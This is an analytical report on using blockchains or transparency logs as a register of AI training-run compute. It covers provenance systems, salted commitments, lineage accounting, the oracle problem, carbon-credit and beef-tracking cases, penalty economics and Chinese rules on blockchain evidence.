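States that fear only secret changes to the ledger don't need a shared blockchain. They can accept a common office and each act as a witness, at much lower cost. If they also fear that the office will refuse filings, they could borrow the two-receipt rule from Certificate Transparency and have developers file with two offices in different countries. A shared blockchain is worth its cost only where states would accept neither arrangement.

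A national regulator has an easier task, because the law already names one office to receive the filings. If the office refused a filing, the developer could keep proof of submission and go to court. The register would receive very few filings, and its witnesses could be a university, the state auditor, a foreign regulator and two competing developers. At least some witnesses should be abroad, since a single government could compel all the domestic ones. For a national register, this arrangement would provide nearly all the protection of a blockchain, and the regulator would have only one system to maintain.

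### Ledger trials in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear safeguards offer the closest precedent for a ledger shared between states. Nuclear plant operators report the material they hold, and inspectors check that none of it has gone to weapons. Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues built a ledger to match one facility's report of a shipment with another's report of its arrival (*Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype*, 2019). Yu, Putra and colleagues tested a permissioned blockchain on a scenario with two countries' accounting systems and their national and international regulators (*The SLUMBAT Demo of Blockchain Based Nuclear Safeguards*, 2021).

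The best documented trial is SLAFKA, launched in March 2020 by Finland's nuclear regulator, the University of New South Wales and the Stimson Center, a Washington research group. Finland was building a repository more than 400 metres underground, meant to receive spent fuel for a century. Inspectors can't physically check fuel once it is down there, so Finland wanted records that nobody could quietly change. The national, European and international inspectorates also didn't compare the balances in their databases, so errors could go unnoticed for long periods.

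SLAFKA used invented data and six fictional participants: two power companies, a repository and three regulators. The partners built it on Hyperledger Fabric, a common framework for permissioned blockchains. Operators could record production, losses, shipments and new measurements, and each operator saw only the material it held or was about to receive. The regulators saw all the material, but the international regulator saw less detail about its location. The trial showed that a shared ledger can enforce such permissions and produce the reports the rules require. Regulators could see changes as operators entered them, whereas existing reports could take 30 to 60 days.

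SLAFKA tested much less of what would matter between rivals. Its developers didn't design it to be secure, and they left out the rules for which other members must approve a transaction, saying they lacked information about what those rules should look like. Only the node that proposed a transaction confirmed that it was valid, so in theory a node could propose and approve an invalid one. SLAFKA is therefore evidence that such a ledger can handle confidential accounts, but not that it can withstand a dishonest member.

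Its treatment of inspections is more useful for a register of training runs. Each batch of material had a "verified" mark that only a regulator could set, and any later transaction with that batch cleared it. The Stimson Center says plainly that incorrect data on a blockchain is still incorrect and that inspectors would continue to visit facilities. In nuclear accounting, the sender and receiver normally both report a shipment, so their reports can be compared. A training run has no receiver, and if the developer owns the data centre, there may be only one report.

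Approval by other members wouldn't fill that gap, because consensus only shows that members agree on what somebody submitted. Five governments running a register could program their nodes to reject an entry with a blank compute field, an end date before its start date or a parent model missing from the register. If a developer reported 8 × 10^24 operations for a run that actually used 1.6 × 10^25, the entry would still pass all those checks. The governments' signatures would prove that the developer had submitted the lower figure and that all five held the same record of it.

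## What blockchain provenance systems offer a register of training runs

Provenance is the record of where a thing came from, who handled it and what they did to it. Since at least 2018, researchers have built ledgers for the provenance of datasets, models and experiments, and several recent ones record training itself. Their hashes, trees and signatures work as described above. The systems differ mainly in who writes the entry, which matters more for a compute figure than how many institutions store the entry.

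### Who writes the entry

*Promoting Distributed Trust in Machine Learning and Computational Simulation* (Bore, Raman and colleagues, 2018) describes an early system built at IBM for researchers who model the spread of malaria. It used Hyperledger Fabric, as SLAFKA later did. A worker program ran a simulation and submitted the result, which joined the ledger only if several other members recomputed it and the answers agreed within a set tolerance. In a test with 144 of these programs, the team distorted the results from a tenth of the sources. Statistical tests clearly separated honest sources from those strongly biased towards one method of preventing malaria, but could not reliably pick out sources that added only random noise. A tighter tolerance sharply increased recomputation. Members can't use this check on a training run that occupied a data centre for months, because they can't repeat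 the run.

Most later systems let the owner write the entry. *Distributed Ledger for Provenance Tracking of Artificial Intelligence Assets* (Lüthi, Gagnaux and Gygli, 2020) describes a program written for the public blockchain Ethereum. The owner of a dataset, algorithm or model registers it by submitting its hash, a web address, a free-form description and a list of the assets it came from. Recording a hospital's whole project to recognise the stages of surgery would have cost less than $3 in fees at the time.

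*SciLedger*, by Hoopes, Hardy and colleagues, describes a system for scientific workflows in which each task uses the output of an earlier one. Researchers first post a block that lists every planned task and the public keys of the scientists who may perform it. Whoever finishes a task writes its record, with the time and the hashes of the input and output. A group of other scientists then validates the record, checking among other things that the signer had permission, and signs it.

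The "Proof of Training Ledger" in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) records the steps within a single training run. The trainer first commits to the dataset and the starting weights. After each step, or at chosen checkpoints, the trainer adds an entry with the step number, the documents used, the test results and a commitment to the new weights. A hash chain links the entries. Xu and colleagues say that the ledger protects the record but doesn't prove that the training was computed correctly. A trainer could make up a series of weights and chain them in the same way. The prototype recorded only a very small text classifier, so it doesn't show how much overhead hashing a frontier model's weights at every step would add.

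*Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records* (Reilly, 2026) is the proposal closest to an official register. It is one person's draft, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, and it has no official standing yet. It covers AI systems in use rather than training runs. Each organisation describes its own systems, and Reilly acknowledges the result: "Registers cannot detect a determined liar".

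Two systems record training runs without relying on the developer to write the entries. The first, *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), places a recording program inside the pipeline of a company that rents out training. The program hashes every dataset and model that enters or leaves, tracks changes to the weights and settings, signs the record with a key generated by trusted hardware, and sends it to a public log. In preliminary tests on two small language models, it slowed training by less than 8%. Its design assumes that the developer, the rental company and the sites that distribute models may cheat, but that the log's operator is honest. Atlas also protects graphics processors (GPUs) less well than ordinary processors, which is a serious gap for a compute register because GPUs or similar chips do nearly all the arithmetic in a large run.

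AIBoMGen (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) is a stricter platform that receives a dataset, a model and settings, does the training itself, and then writes and signs the record. Producing the signed record added about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. Developers can't run their own code, which could falsify the record, and can only choose from a few approved workflows for simple prediction tasks. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform.

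AIBoMGen would produce the most trustworthy entries of these systems, but it is the least suited to frontier training, where developers write their own code and often control the machines. Atlas is more flexible. The cloud company could run the recording program if a developer rents its chips, but a developer that owns the data centre would be running the program that reports on its own training.

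A register would also need to record the number of operations in a training run, which these systems tend to leave out. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists the claims a developer could sign about a run and tie to the hash of the finished model: the data, code, software environment, settings, chip type, and start and end times. Neither this list nor Reilly's includes the number of operations. RFC 9943, an internet standards document, now specifies an architecture for registering signed statements and issuing receipts for them, according to *AIREP* (2026). Reilly designed his records to fit that architecture, and a regulator could do the same with a form that has a compute field.

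### Changes, dates and signatures

A register of training runs can detect changes in almost the same way as a blockchain provenance system. If the compute figure is part of the hashed entry and outsiders hold the root hashes, nobody can lower it later without being detected.

Provenance systems extend this protection to files outside the ledger. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) proposes that publishers sign their models and record the signatures in the public log run by Sigstore, a project for securing open-source software. Users can then check that they downloaded the same model as everyone else. In a training register, a hash of the final weights would prevent a developer from claiming later that an entry described some other model. This works only if the regulator, or someone it trusts, can obtain the weights and hash them.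 Developers often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, which changes the hash, so the register would need a separate hash for the rounded version. A matching hash identifies the model but doesn't show how much compute was used to train it, because a file of weights doesn't contain a count of the operations that produced it.

The Proof of Training Ledger computes its dataset root by hashing a list of document identifiers. Unless each identifier is a hash of the document's text, someone could rewrite the documents without changing the root.

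A ledger can prove the order of events only if the developer sends something out while they are happening. The Proof of Training Ledger links each step to the one before, but a developer could build the whole chain in an afternoon after the run ended. To prevent this, the developer could send the regulator the latest link every day, a total of 3,200 bytes for a 100-day run. The developer could then no longer rewrite the first month's records in the third month, but it could still prepare false records in advance.

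Attributing a record to someone requires knowing who controls the key that signed it. SciLedger deliberately lets scientists take part without revealing their identities, which doesn't help a regulator that may need to fine a company. Sigstore ties a single-use key to an online account that the signer has shown they control. But accounts can be stolen. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. AIBoMGen currently signs every record with one key that belongs to the platform, so the signature identifies the platform and not the customer.

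For a training register, the regulator should link each key to a legal entity before accepting any filings. New York's disclosure statement already includes a company's names, owners and contact people, and it could include a public key as well. Reilly would also record every change of key on the register, so that later readers know which key was valid when. A developer that filed 8 × 10^24 operations would then find it hard to blame the figure on a clerk's typing error, because its own signature would cover it.

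### Lineage

A model's lineage is the chain of earlier models it was built from. A register needs lineage to add up the compute used across that chain, as with the runs of 7 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^24 operations that crossed the EU threshold only in combination. Lüthi and colleagues store lineage as a graph that links every asset to its parents. In Atlas, the signed record of a new model includes the hash of each input's signed record, so a verifier can trace the model back to its original data, and an old record that had been altered would no longer match its hash. Vandendriessche and colleagues leave linking AIBoMGen's records to future work.

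With such a graph, a reader can calculate the total compute T behind a model m as

T(m) = sum of c(r) over every run r in the model's ancestry,

where c(r) is the compute of run r and each run counts once. Counting each run once matters when two lines of descent meet. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 operations. It trains one copy further on computer code, with 1 × 10^24 operations, and another on medical texts, with 2 × 10^24. It then averages the weights of the two copies, a technique called model merging that takes hardly any computation. The coding model has a total of 7 × 10^24 and the medical model 8 × 10^24. Adding these totals gives 1.5 × 10^25, well above the EU threshold, but it counts the base model twice. The correct sum is 9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. A reader can find the mistake only if the register stores each run's own figure and its parents,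 and not just a running total for each model.

The register can link a model to its parent only if the parent has its own entry and the developer names it in the parent field. A company that starts from another company's freely available weights may find that nobody registered them, in which case it could at least enter the hash of the file it downloaded. A developer could also hide a parent by claiming to have started from random weights. Atlas would detect this, because its program hashes whatever weights the training loads, but only in a pipeline that runs the program. Elsewhere, the parent field records only what the developer claims. The register would also need a second type of link, for models whose outputs served as training data, since Erben and colleagues propose rules for counting those models' compute too.

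If a developer raises the figure for a base model, the total for every descendant rises as well. SciLedger tracks corrections by keeping one Merkle tree of a workflow's valid records and another of its invalid ones. It puts both roots in each new block, so the latest block shows which earlier records are still valid. An older system, SciBlock, invalidated everything before a chosen time, including work the error had not affected. Hoopes and colleagues designed SciLedger to invalidate only the records it has to. A training register could similarly flag the descendants of a corrected model without changing the status of other entries.

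### Keeping the evidence

A blockchain survives the loss of any one copy, but the copies often hold little of the data. SciLedger and the Ethereum system both keep the data in outside storage, because a blockchain has no room for large files. If that storage fails, the data is lost.

The register's entries would be easy to preserve, since each would take up a few kilobytes and every witness or node with permission to read them could hold the full text. The supporting evidence is far larger. One saved copy of a model with a trillion weights fills two terabytes at two bytes per weight, and a developer saves many copies during a run. These files and the logs from the chips would normally stay with the developer, who may have a reason to get rid of them. They would remain available only if the law required the developer to keep them for a set period or if someone else held a copy. Reilly's draft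 requires the register's operator to deposit the latest root with an independent archive, which protects the ledger but not the developer's files.

### Hiding a compute figure

Developers may not want competitors to know how much compute they used. The Ethereum system would not keep this private, because it publishes all the descriptive information. Lüthi and colleagues leave open which parts should be private.

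Putting a plain hash of the figure on the ledger would not hide the figure. Suppose the form asks for three digits and a power of ten, such as 1.60 × 10^25. There are 900 values from 1.00 to 9.99, so if the exponent is from 20 to 28, there are 900 × 9 = 8,100 possible figures. A competitor could hash all of them on a laptop in a fraction of a second and see which hash matched the ledger. Asking for six digits would raise the number only to 8.1 million, which is still easy to search.

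A commitment solves this by mixing in a random value, called a salt. In Reilly's design, the commitment to a field is

c = H(n, s, v),

where n is the name of the field, s is a salt of at least 128 bits and v is the value. The ledger shows c, and the developer keeps s and v. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible salts. At a trillion guesses a second, a competitor would need about 10^19 years to try them all for just one of the 8,100 figures.

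To reveal the figure, the developer gives the regulator v and s, and the regulator computes the hash and compares it with c. The developer can't claim it committed to 8.00 × 10^24, because nobody can feasibly find a second salt that gives the same hash with the lower figure.

Every field needs its own salt. If the developer used the same salt for the number of chips and the compute figure, then revealed the number of chips to an electricity supplier, the supplier would learn the salt and could find the compute figure in 8,100 tries. The hash also includes the field's name, so that the developer can't pass off one field's value as another's. Reilly arranges an entry's commitments in a small Merkle tree, which lets the developer reveal one field and prove that it belongs to the entry while the rest stay hidden. The signed message that reveals a field also names the recipient, which helps to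 trace a leak.

In Reilly's design, the organisation keeps the values and salts so that it can comply with a demand to erase personal data by destroying them. The commitment stays on the ledger, but nobody can open it any more. This would be dangerous in a training register, because a developer under investigation could destroy a compute figure and its salt, then say that it had lost the file. The regulator should therefore receive every value and salt with each filing and check them against the commitments immediately. It could then also add up compute across a model's ancestors, which the public can't do with hidden figures. A reasonable compromise would be for the developer to publish a range, such as "above 10^25", and commit to the exact figure, and for the regulator to confirm that the two agree.

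Commitments would also suit the data field. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that developers commit to their training data in a way that lets them prove later whether a given document was in the set. A publisher in a copyright dispute could find out whether its book was included without seeing the rest of the data. The proof would apply to the set the developer committed to, which may differ from the one it trained on.

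### When to write the entry

SciLedger requires a full plan before the first task, and AIBoMGen accepts only workflows that its operators have approved. But developers of large models try many designs and abandon most of them, return to an earlier checkpoint when something goes wrong, and sometimes keep updating a model with no planned end. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets scientists explore off the ledger and post a plan for each attempt they want checked. The ledger keeps all of these attempts.

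For a compute register, the timing also depends on when the developer knows the compute figure. Erben and colleagues distinguish six points at which a developer could notify the EU. Each successive point gives more certainty but less warning.

| Point | Usual timing | What the developer knows | What an entry could offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Approximate size of the model, most compute available | Longest warning, very uncertain figure |
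| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Design, rough size, amount of data | Early notice, still a rough figure |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Settings tested in smaller runs | A better estimate, though plans may change |
| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, chips set aside | A confident forecast before most of the spending |
| Start of training | First day | First measurements of actual use | The real start date, too late for prevention |
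| End of training | Typically 2–6 months after the start | Final compute | The exact figure, after the fact |

They recommend registering a run at the fourth point, when the developer commits resources. By then the developer can state the number and type of chips for each phase, how efficiently it expects to use them, the shortest and longest likely duration, and the method behind its estimate. Earlier entries would fill the register with runs that change or never take place.

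An append-only ledger can record a training run at several points. The developer could file a forecast when it commits resources, add the start date on the first day and add the final figure at the end, and all three entries would remain visible. A developer that forecast 1.6 × 10^25 operations and then reported 8 × 10^24 might have a good explanation, such as a run that stopped early, but the regulator would know to ask. A developer that planned from the outset to deceive the regulator would enter the lower figure both times, so the entries would show no discrepancy.

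The register needs a rule for restarts. Suppose a run reaches 1.0 × 10^25 operations, the developer finds a fault, and training resumes from a checkpoint saved at 0.8 × 10^25. The resumed run finishes at 1.6 × 10^25, including the operations before the checkpoint. The chips have performed 1.8 × 10^25 operations, but 0.2 × 10^25 of them did not contribute to the final weights. Erben and colleagues by default count the computation that contributes directly to a released model's weights, which gives 1.6 × 10^25. An inspector who compares the entry with electricity bills or chip logs would find the higher figure. The entry should give both figures and the hash of the checkpoint from which training resumed.

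Continuous training has no obvious moment of commitment. Erben and colleagues suggest that the developer notify the regulator when it adopts a training schedule that it expects to cross the threshold within a defined period. On a ledger, the developer could then file a running total each month, linking each entry to the previous one as its parent. A model that starts at 8.5 × 10^24 operations and receives another 4 × 10^23 each month would reach 1.01 × 10^25 after four months. If the developer had planned those updates from the start, it should have notified the regulator then, not in the fourth month.

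A similar problem arises when one company trains another company's model further. Erben and colleagues propose requiring notification once it is reasonably certain that the original and new compute will together exceed the threshold. The second company can work this out only if it knows the first company's figure, which a confidential register would hide. Either the first company would have to reveal its figure to the second, or the regulator would have to add the two figures and tell the second company the result.

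The timing of an entry reveals information even when every figure is hidden. If a developer filed a forecast when it committed resources, competitors would learn that it was about to start a large run. The final entry, some months later, would suggest that a new model was nearly ready. Reilly warns that the number of entries and the presence or absence of optional fields also reveal information, and recommends publishing entries in batches on a fixed schedule and giving them all the same set of fields.

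The regulator could publish entries in monthly batches and still have each filing dated to within a day by sending witnesses a new root every day. Holding back the roots until the end of the month as well would lose that precision. The entries, including the developers' names, would stay hidden from the public until the monthly batch. The witnesses would see that the ledger had grown by one entry but not who had filed it, though a competitor might make a good guess because only a handful of companies can afford such a run.

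## The oracle problem: why an intact record can be false

Blockchain developers use "oracle" to mean anything that brings outside information onto a ledger, such as a temperature sensor in a shipping container, a program that looks up exchange rates, or a person filling in a form. The oracle problem is that nobody can tell from the ledger alone whether that information is true. Encyclopedia.pub traces the phrase to a Reddit post about running bets and crowdfunding on Bitcoin, which would require a program to depend on information about the world that Bitcoin's members couldn't confirm among themselves.

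In a register of training runs, the oracle is whoever fills in the compute field, usually an employee of the developer. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019) illustrates the oracle problem with a faulty sensor that records wrong readings, and notes that the same thing can happen in any digital system. A regulator with an ordinary database would also have this problem, but might be less likely to assume that the technology had solved it.

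### Unaltered, authentic or true

A reader of the entry with 8 × 10^24 operations might want to know any of these things:

- **The data is unaltered.** The figure is the one that somebody originally filed.
- **The data came from this source.** The developer named in the entry is the one who filed it.
- **The data is true.** The run used 8 × 10^24 operations.

Hashes and old roots support the claim that the data is unaltered, and signatures support the claim about its source, but none of them support the claim that the data is true. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the research group IC3, makes the same distinction for oracles in general. An oracle can ensure that a weather report came from a chosen website, but not that it is raining in New York. The survey adds that a trustworthy source is often a good substitute for trustworthy data, and much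 of the practical use of oracles depends on this.

One example is a woman who wants to convince a lender that her credit score is above 700. A screenshot of her bank's website is easy to forge. The encrypted page she receives wouldn't convince the lender either, because she shares the key that protects it with the bank and could have made the page herself. Newer methods split that key between her and the oracle during the connection, so neither can forge the page alone. She can then prove that the bank's website shows a score above 700 without revealing the rest of the page. The lender believes the score because the bank calculated it and has little reason to inflate it.

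A developer could use the same method to prove what a cloud company's billing page shows about the developer's chip rental. But if the developer owns the data centre, the page is its own, and the method would prove only that its website matches its filing.

Even a source that works perfectly can mislead. Some cameras sign each photograph they take, and a publisher can put the signature on a blockchain. Allen and colleagues point out that someone could photograph an AI-generated picture displayed on a good monitor. The signature would be valid because the camera did take the photograph. They apply the same reasoning to records of how developers trained their models: "A blockchain record of provenance is not a proof of provenance."

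A ledger can prove some facts by itself because they are facts about the ledger. China Justice Observer, a site on Chinese law, distinguishes data generated on a blockchain from data generated elsewhere whose hash someone later uploads. A bitcoin transfer is generated on the blockchain, since recording the transfer is what moves the money. In a register, the order of filings and the latest amendment to an entry are also facts of this kind. The number of operations in a training run originates outside the register, because chips in a data centre performed them before anyone recorded the total.

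### The argument in three steps

The reason that a ledger can't detect the false figure fits into a short argument.

1. A ledger's checks use only data that people have submitted.
2. A developer can submit the same data whether or not its claim is true.
3. Therefore the checks give the same verdict in both cases.

Suppose two developers each report training a model with 8 × 10^24 operations. The first report is accurate, but the second developer actually used 1.6 × 10^25. Their ledger entries are identical except for names and keys.

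| Check | What it compares | Result for the false entry |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the form | The entry with the rules for a valid filing | Passes: no field is blank and the dates are in order |
| Signature | The entry with the developer's public key | Passes: the developer did sign it |
| Commitment | The figure and its salt with the published hash | Passes: the developer committed to 8 × 10^24 |
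| Inclusion proof | The entry with the current root | Passes: the entry is in the ledger |
| Consistency proof | The current root with an older one | Passes: nobody has changed the entry |
| Witness signatures | The current root with the one each witness last signed | Passes: all readers see the same false figure |
| Consensus | The members' copies with each other | Passes: all members hold the same false figure |
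| Timestamp | The root with a copy kept outside | Passes: the developer had filed the figure by that date |
| Total across parent models | The figures in the model's ancestry | Gives 8 × 10^24, since the run had no parent |

A regulator could add a stricter rule that compares the compute figure with the number of chips and the length of the run. The other fields in this entry are correct, so the lower figure would make the chips look half as productive as they were. If they ran at 40% of their maximum speed, the entry would imply 20%. The regulator might question that, but it wouldn't prove the entry false, because some honest runs are inefficient. A more careful developer could also hide the mismatch by entering fewer chips or a shorter run.

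Probability gives another way to put the conclusion. A regulator's odds that an entry is true, after it passes a check, are

odds after = odds before × P(pass | true) / P(pass | false).

If a regulator initially believes that nine in ten entries are true, the odds that a given entry is true are 9 to 1. True entries and well-prepared false ones both pass the ledger's checks with probability 1, so the odds remain 9 to 1 after an entry passes. Adding witnesses or using a longer hash changes neither probability. *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (2025) calls the problem epistemological rather than purely technical in this sense. Its example is a false MIT degree certificate, which a blockchain can't stop someone from uploading.

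### When a false entry is harder to write

The argument's second step is its weakest because it isn't true of every kind of claim. Both main exceptions matter for training runs.

One exception is an event that somebody else saw. An example comes from the first Chinese case to accept blockchain evidence, which the Hangzhou Internet Court decided in June 2018. *How Chinese Courts Review Electronic Evidence Stored on Blockchain?* (Yu, 2021) describes how a media company believed that another firm's website had copied one of its articles. It worried that the firm would delete the page, so it sent the address to an evidence-preservation service. The service's software took a screenshot, downloaded the page's source code and logged each step. It then hashed the results and put the hash on two blockchains, one of them Bitcoin.

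The court asked whether the service was independent of both parties, whether its method of capturing the page was reliable, and whether the hashes matched. Only the last question concerned the blockchains. The service had captured the page directly from the website, so the company couldn't simply have submitted a screenshot it had made itself.

The Asterisk essay suggests that the developer and the data centre both file, which could serve a similar purpose. Suppose the data centre's filing would expose 80% of false compute figures and never contradict a true one. Then 20% of false figures would pass, and odds of 9 to 1 that a figure is true would rise to 45 to 1 once it passed. The gain disappears if the two companies agree on a story beforehand. A register could also use instruments that the developer doesn't control.

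The other exception is data that nobody can produce without doing the work. Bitcoin relies on this. To add a block, a member has to find a number that, hashed with the block, gives a result starting with a long run of zeros. No known method is faster than trying numbers one after another. Finding a hash that starts with 40 zero bits takes about 1.1 trillion attempts on average, but anyone can check it by computing a single hash. The block is therefore evidence that somebody did the work, and members need no outside witness.

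A number in a compute field does not show that the work was done, since a large number is as easy to type as a small one. Even evidence of the work would only set a minimum. The developer in the example did more work than it declared, so it could honestly prove that it had performed at least 8 × 10^24 operations. Requiring such a proof would catch a company that exaggerated its compute to impress investors, but not one that understated it to stay under a threshold. Replay and cryptographic proofs of training, which tie a record to particular training steps, face the same problem.

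### Beef and carbon credits

Companies have already used blockchains to vouch for goods that buyers can't easily inspect. In December 2018, QUT, a university in Queensland, announced that it and the company BeefLedger were tracking three tonnes of Australian beef from the town of Casino to China (QUT 2018). They wanted to stop sellers passing off other meat as Australian. The project combined a blockchain with sensors, packaging designed to prevent substitution, and an app that would let shoppers check where their steak came from.

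A blockchain that tracks meat to a supermarket records the movements of the package, but the shopper cares about the meat inside. Craig Heraghty, who led the agribusiness practice at the accounting firm PwC, said in Tech Wire Asia's *Supermarkets like Walmart, Coles, to ultimately uphold blockchain systems* that "the weakest link is the piece of sticky tape". If someone opens a box, swaps the meat and reseals the box without disturbing the sensors, every later entry will correctly describe the box's journey even though it holds the wrong meat.

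The project's own researchers came to a similar view. *Garbage In Garbage Out* (Powell, Foth and colleagues, 2021) warns that the data on a blockchain may be "immutable garbage" and suggests that a supply chain should aim for common knowledge rather than absolute truth. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This is a reasonable aim for an exporter, a shipping company and an importer, who handle the same boxes and can object if a record looks wrong. It is less useful for a register of training runs, where the developer may be the only party that knows what happened. The register can make it common knowledge that the developer filed a figure of 8 × 10^24, but this doesn't show that the figure is correct.

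Carbon credits are a larger and better documented case, and here the records on the blockchain were accurate. A credit is supposed to stand for one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project, such as a dam or a forest, kept out of the atmosphere. Verra runs the largest registry of these credits. From October 2021, the company Toucan let owners move their credits to a blockchain. The owner permanently retired a credit in Verra's registry, naming a blockchain wallet as the beneficiary, and Toucan issued a token in its place. Anyone could trace the token back to a real Verra credit.

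In *Zombies on the blockchain*, Badgley and Cullenward (2022) examined the 21.6 million carbon credits that had been moved onto a blockchain through Toucan by April 2022. About 28% came from what they called zombie projects, which had either gone two years without a recorded retirement before Toucan arrived or made more than 95% of their retirements through it. One was a hydropower project in Yunnan, China, that had operated since 2006. It recorded its first retirement in December 2021, through Toucan, and more than two million others followed within months. The National's *Crypto platform launched to stop useless carbon offsets faces backlash* (2022) names the dam as Dayingjiang-3 and reports that the buyers were anonymous.

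Almost all of the credits (99.9%) came from projects too old for the international aviation industry's offsetting scheme. The scheme excludes older projects because many would probably have gone ahead without money from credits, in which case the credits represent no extra reduction in emissions. Age and a lack of buyers are warning signs, but they don't prove that any particular credit was worthless. KlimaDAO, which held many of the tokens, published a more favourable analysis, but Cullenward (2022) replied in *A response to KlimaDAO's analysis of Base Carbon Tonne tokens* that none of KlimaDAO's data rebutted the finding about age and quality.

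The blockchain couldn't have caught the problem, because the problem didn't involve tampering. According to Badgley and Cullenward, Toucan's design assumed that someone else had already assessed quality. Toucan relied on Verra for that, and buyers relied on Toucan. A register shared between countries could go wrong in the same way. A foreign government might see an entry on an official ledger and assume that the home regulator had checked the figure, when the regulator had only recorded it.

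The trade also attracted credits that nobody had wanted, because their owners could now sell them at a profit. Renewable energy credits sold for $1 to $2 in mid-2021, while Toucan's tokens sold for $5 to $8 when they launched. Speculation in cryptocurrencies probably explains much of that gap, so it doesn't measure how far buyers trusted the ledger.

Toucan responded that it had designed the token with KlimaDAO to "sweep the floor" of low-quality credits, and that its system's openness had made the criticism possible. The point about openness is fair, since Badgley and Cullenward call the visible transactions an improvement on ordinary carbon markets. But to judge the credits, they needed each project's age and sales history, which they took from Verra's registry. Verra later banned converting retired credits into tokens.

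### Asking several sources

Blockchain developers usually respond to the oracle problem by using more oracles. A committee of programs fetches the same information separately, and a rule combines the answers, for example by taking the median and discarding outliers. Allen and colleagues describe this as a common design, which works as long as the dishonest share of the committee stays below some limit, such as a third.

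A majority vote among several programs works well for an exchange rate, because each program can consult different exchanges and anyone who doubts the result can look up the price. If seven programs each have a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of one another, the chance that at least four are wrong at once is about 0.27%, so the vote is far more reliable than any single program.

Suppose the seven programs now have to find out how much compute a run used. If only the developer knows, all seven have to ask the developer, and all seven report 8 × 10^24. Their agreement is no more reliable than a single answer, because if the developer's figure is wrong, all seven reports are wrong. Encyclopedia.pub makes a related point about Chainlink, a company that weights its oracles by reputation. This method copes with breakdowns, but the companies that control the service could still collude.

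Voting could even make matters worse. Suppose six programs read the developer's own dashboard and a seventh reads an electricity supplier's records, which suggest about twice as much computation. A rule that discards outliers would throw away the only independent evidence. A regulator should want a rule that opens an inquiry after even one well-founded disagreement.

### Fines and deposits

A penalty can make developers less willing to write a false entry, though it doesn't help anyone recognise one. In the formula above, it would raise the odds, before any check, that an entry is true. How much depends on the size of the fine, the chance that someone discovers the lie, and what the developer gains by lying.

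Under New York's RAISE Act, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The act doesn't require developers to file a compute figure, but suppose a register applied the same limits to false figures. A developer with a 10% chance of being caught would then face an expected fine of at most $100,000 for a first violation, which is 0.1% of the cost of a $100 million training run. Even if the developer were certain to be caught, the maximum fine would be only 1% of that cost.

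The cost of the run gives a sense of scale, but a developer deciding whether to lie would compare the fine with the savings. Suppose that staying below the threshold spares it $2 million in evaluations, security work and delay. With a chance of discovery p and a gain G, the fine F has to satisfy

F > G / p

to make the lie a bad bet. At a 10% chance of discovery, that means a fine of more than $20 million. A $1 million fine would never be enough on its own, though the developer might also fear losing customers or facing lawsuits.

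The EU's maximum fine is much higher. The AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million. At that fine, a lie that saved $2 million would lose money on average if the chance of discovery were above 0.67%. The actual fine could be well below the maximum, which would raise the break-even chance. Still, a fine that grows with the company, unlike New York's, can deter a large developer even when discovery is unlikely.

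Developers could also have to pay deposits when they register, and lose them if they cheat, as Ethereum's software already requires of its members. This would help with small or foreign companies, from which a regulator might struggle to collect a fine. But the deposit would have to be as large as the fine it replaced, and a $20 million deposit would burden honest developers too.

Software can confiscate a deposit automatically when the offence is visible on the ledger. If a member signs two conflicting blocks, for example, the two signatures are the proof. A false compute figure leaves no such trace, so a person would have to weigh evidence from elsewhere and decide. The value of p in the formula therefore depends on audits, whistleblowers and outside records, and the ledger alone does not raise it.

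Both penalties also require someone who can be held liable, which is another reason to link every key to a legal entity. *Cool, But What About Oracles?* (2024), a study of blockchains in accounting, goes further and recommends that each signature belong to a real authority that is accountable for the truth of the data, which implies that truth has to be established outside the ledger.

### How Chinese courts treat blockchain evidence

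China's court rules treat whether a record is intact as a separate question from whether it is true. Under Article 16 of the Supreme People's Court's *Online Litigation Rules of the People's Courts* (2021), if a party submits data stored on a blockchain and a technical check finds it consistent, the court may presume that nobody has tampered with the data since its upload, unless there is enough evidence to the contrary. If the other side gives good reasons to doubt this, Article 17 lists what the court must examine, including whether a party has an interest in the platform that stored the data and has interfered with it.

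Under Article 18, if a party claims that data was already false before it was uploaded, and supports that claim, the court must look into it. The court can require whoever submitted the data to prove that it was authentic before the upload, and can consider where the data came from, how it was generated and stored, and whether a notary, a third party or related records support it. If the submitter can offer neither evidence nor a reasonable explanation, and nothing else supports the data, the court must not accept it as authentic.

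Chinese legal scholars draw the same distinction. In *电子数据的技术性鉴真*, an article on authenticating electronic data by technical means, Xie (2022) concludes that these methods can settle only whether data is formally authentic and can't guarantee that its content is true.

In practice, it is harder to keep the question of whether a record is intact separate from whether it is true. Guo (2026), in *区块链技术下数据存证的法律效力研究*, a study of the legal force of blockchain evidence, gives the example of an online lender that invents loan records in its own database and then uploads them to a blockchain. Uploading them makes them seem more credible and so harder to challenge. Guo cites research finding that some courts had accepted blockchain evidence without explaining why, and warns that some judges are satisfied once a certificate mentions a blockchain. The party with the blockchain record is often a large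 platform, and the party disputing it may be a customer who can't afford an expert.

Article 16 presumes only that nobody has altered the data since its upload. This is easy to confuse with presuming that the data is true, as Guo's own account of the rules does.

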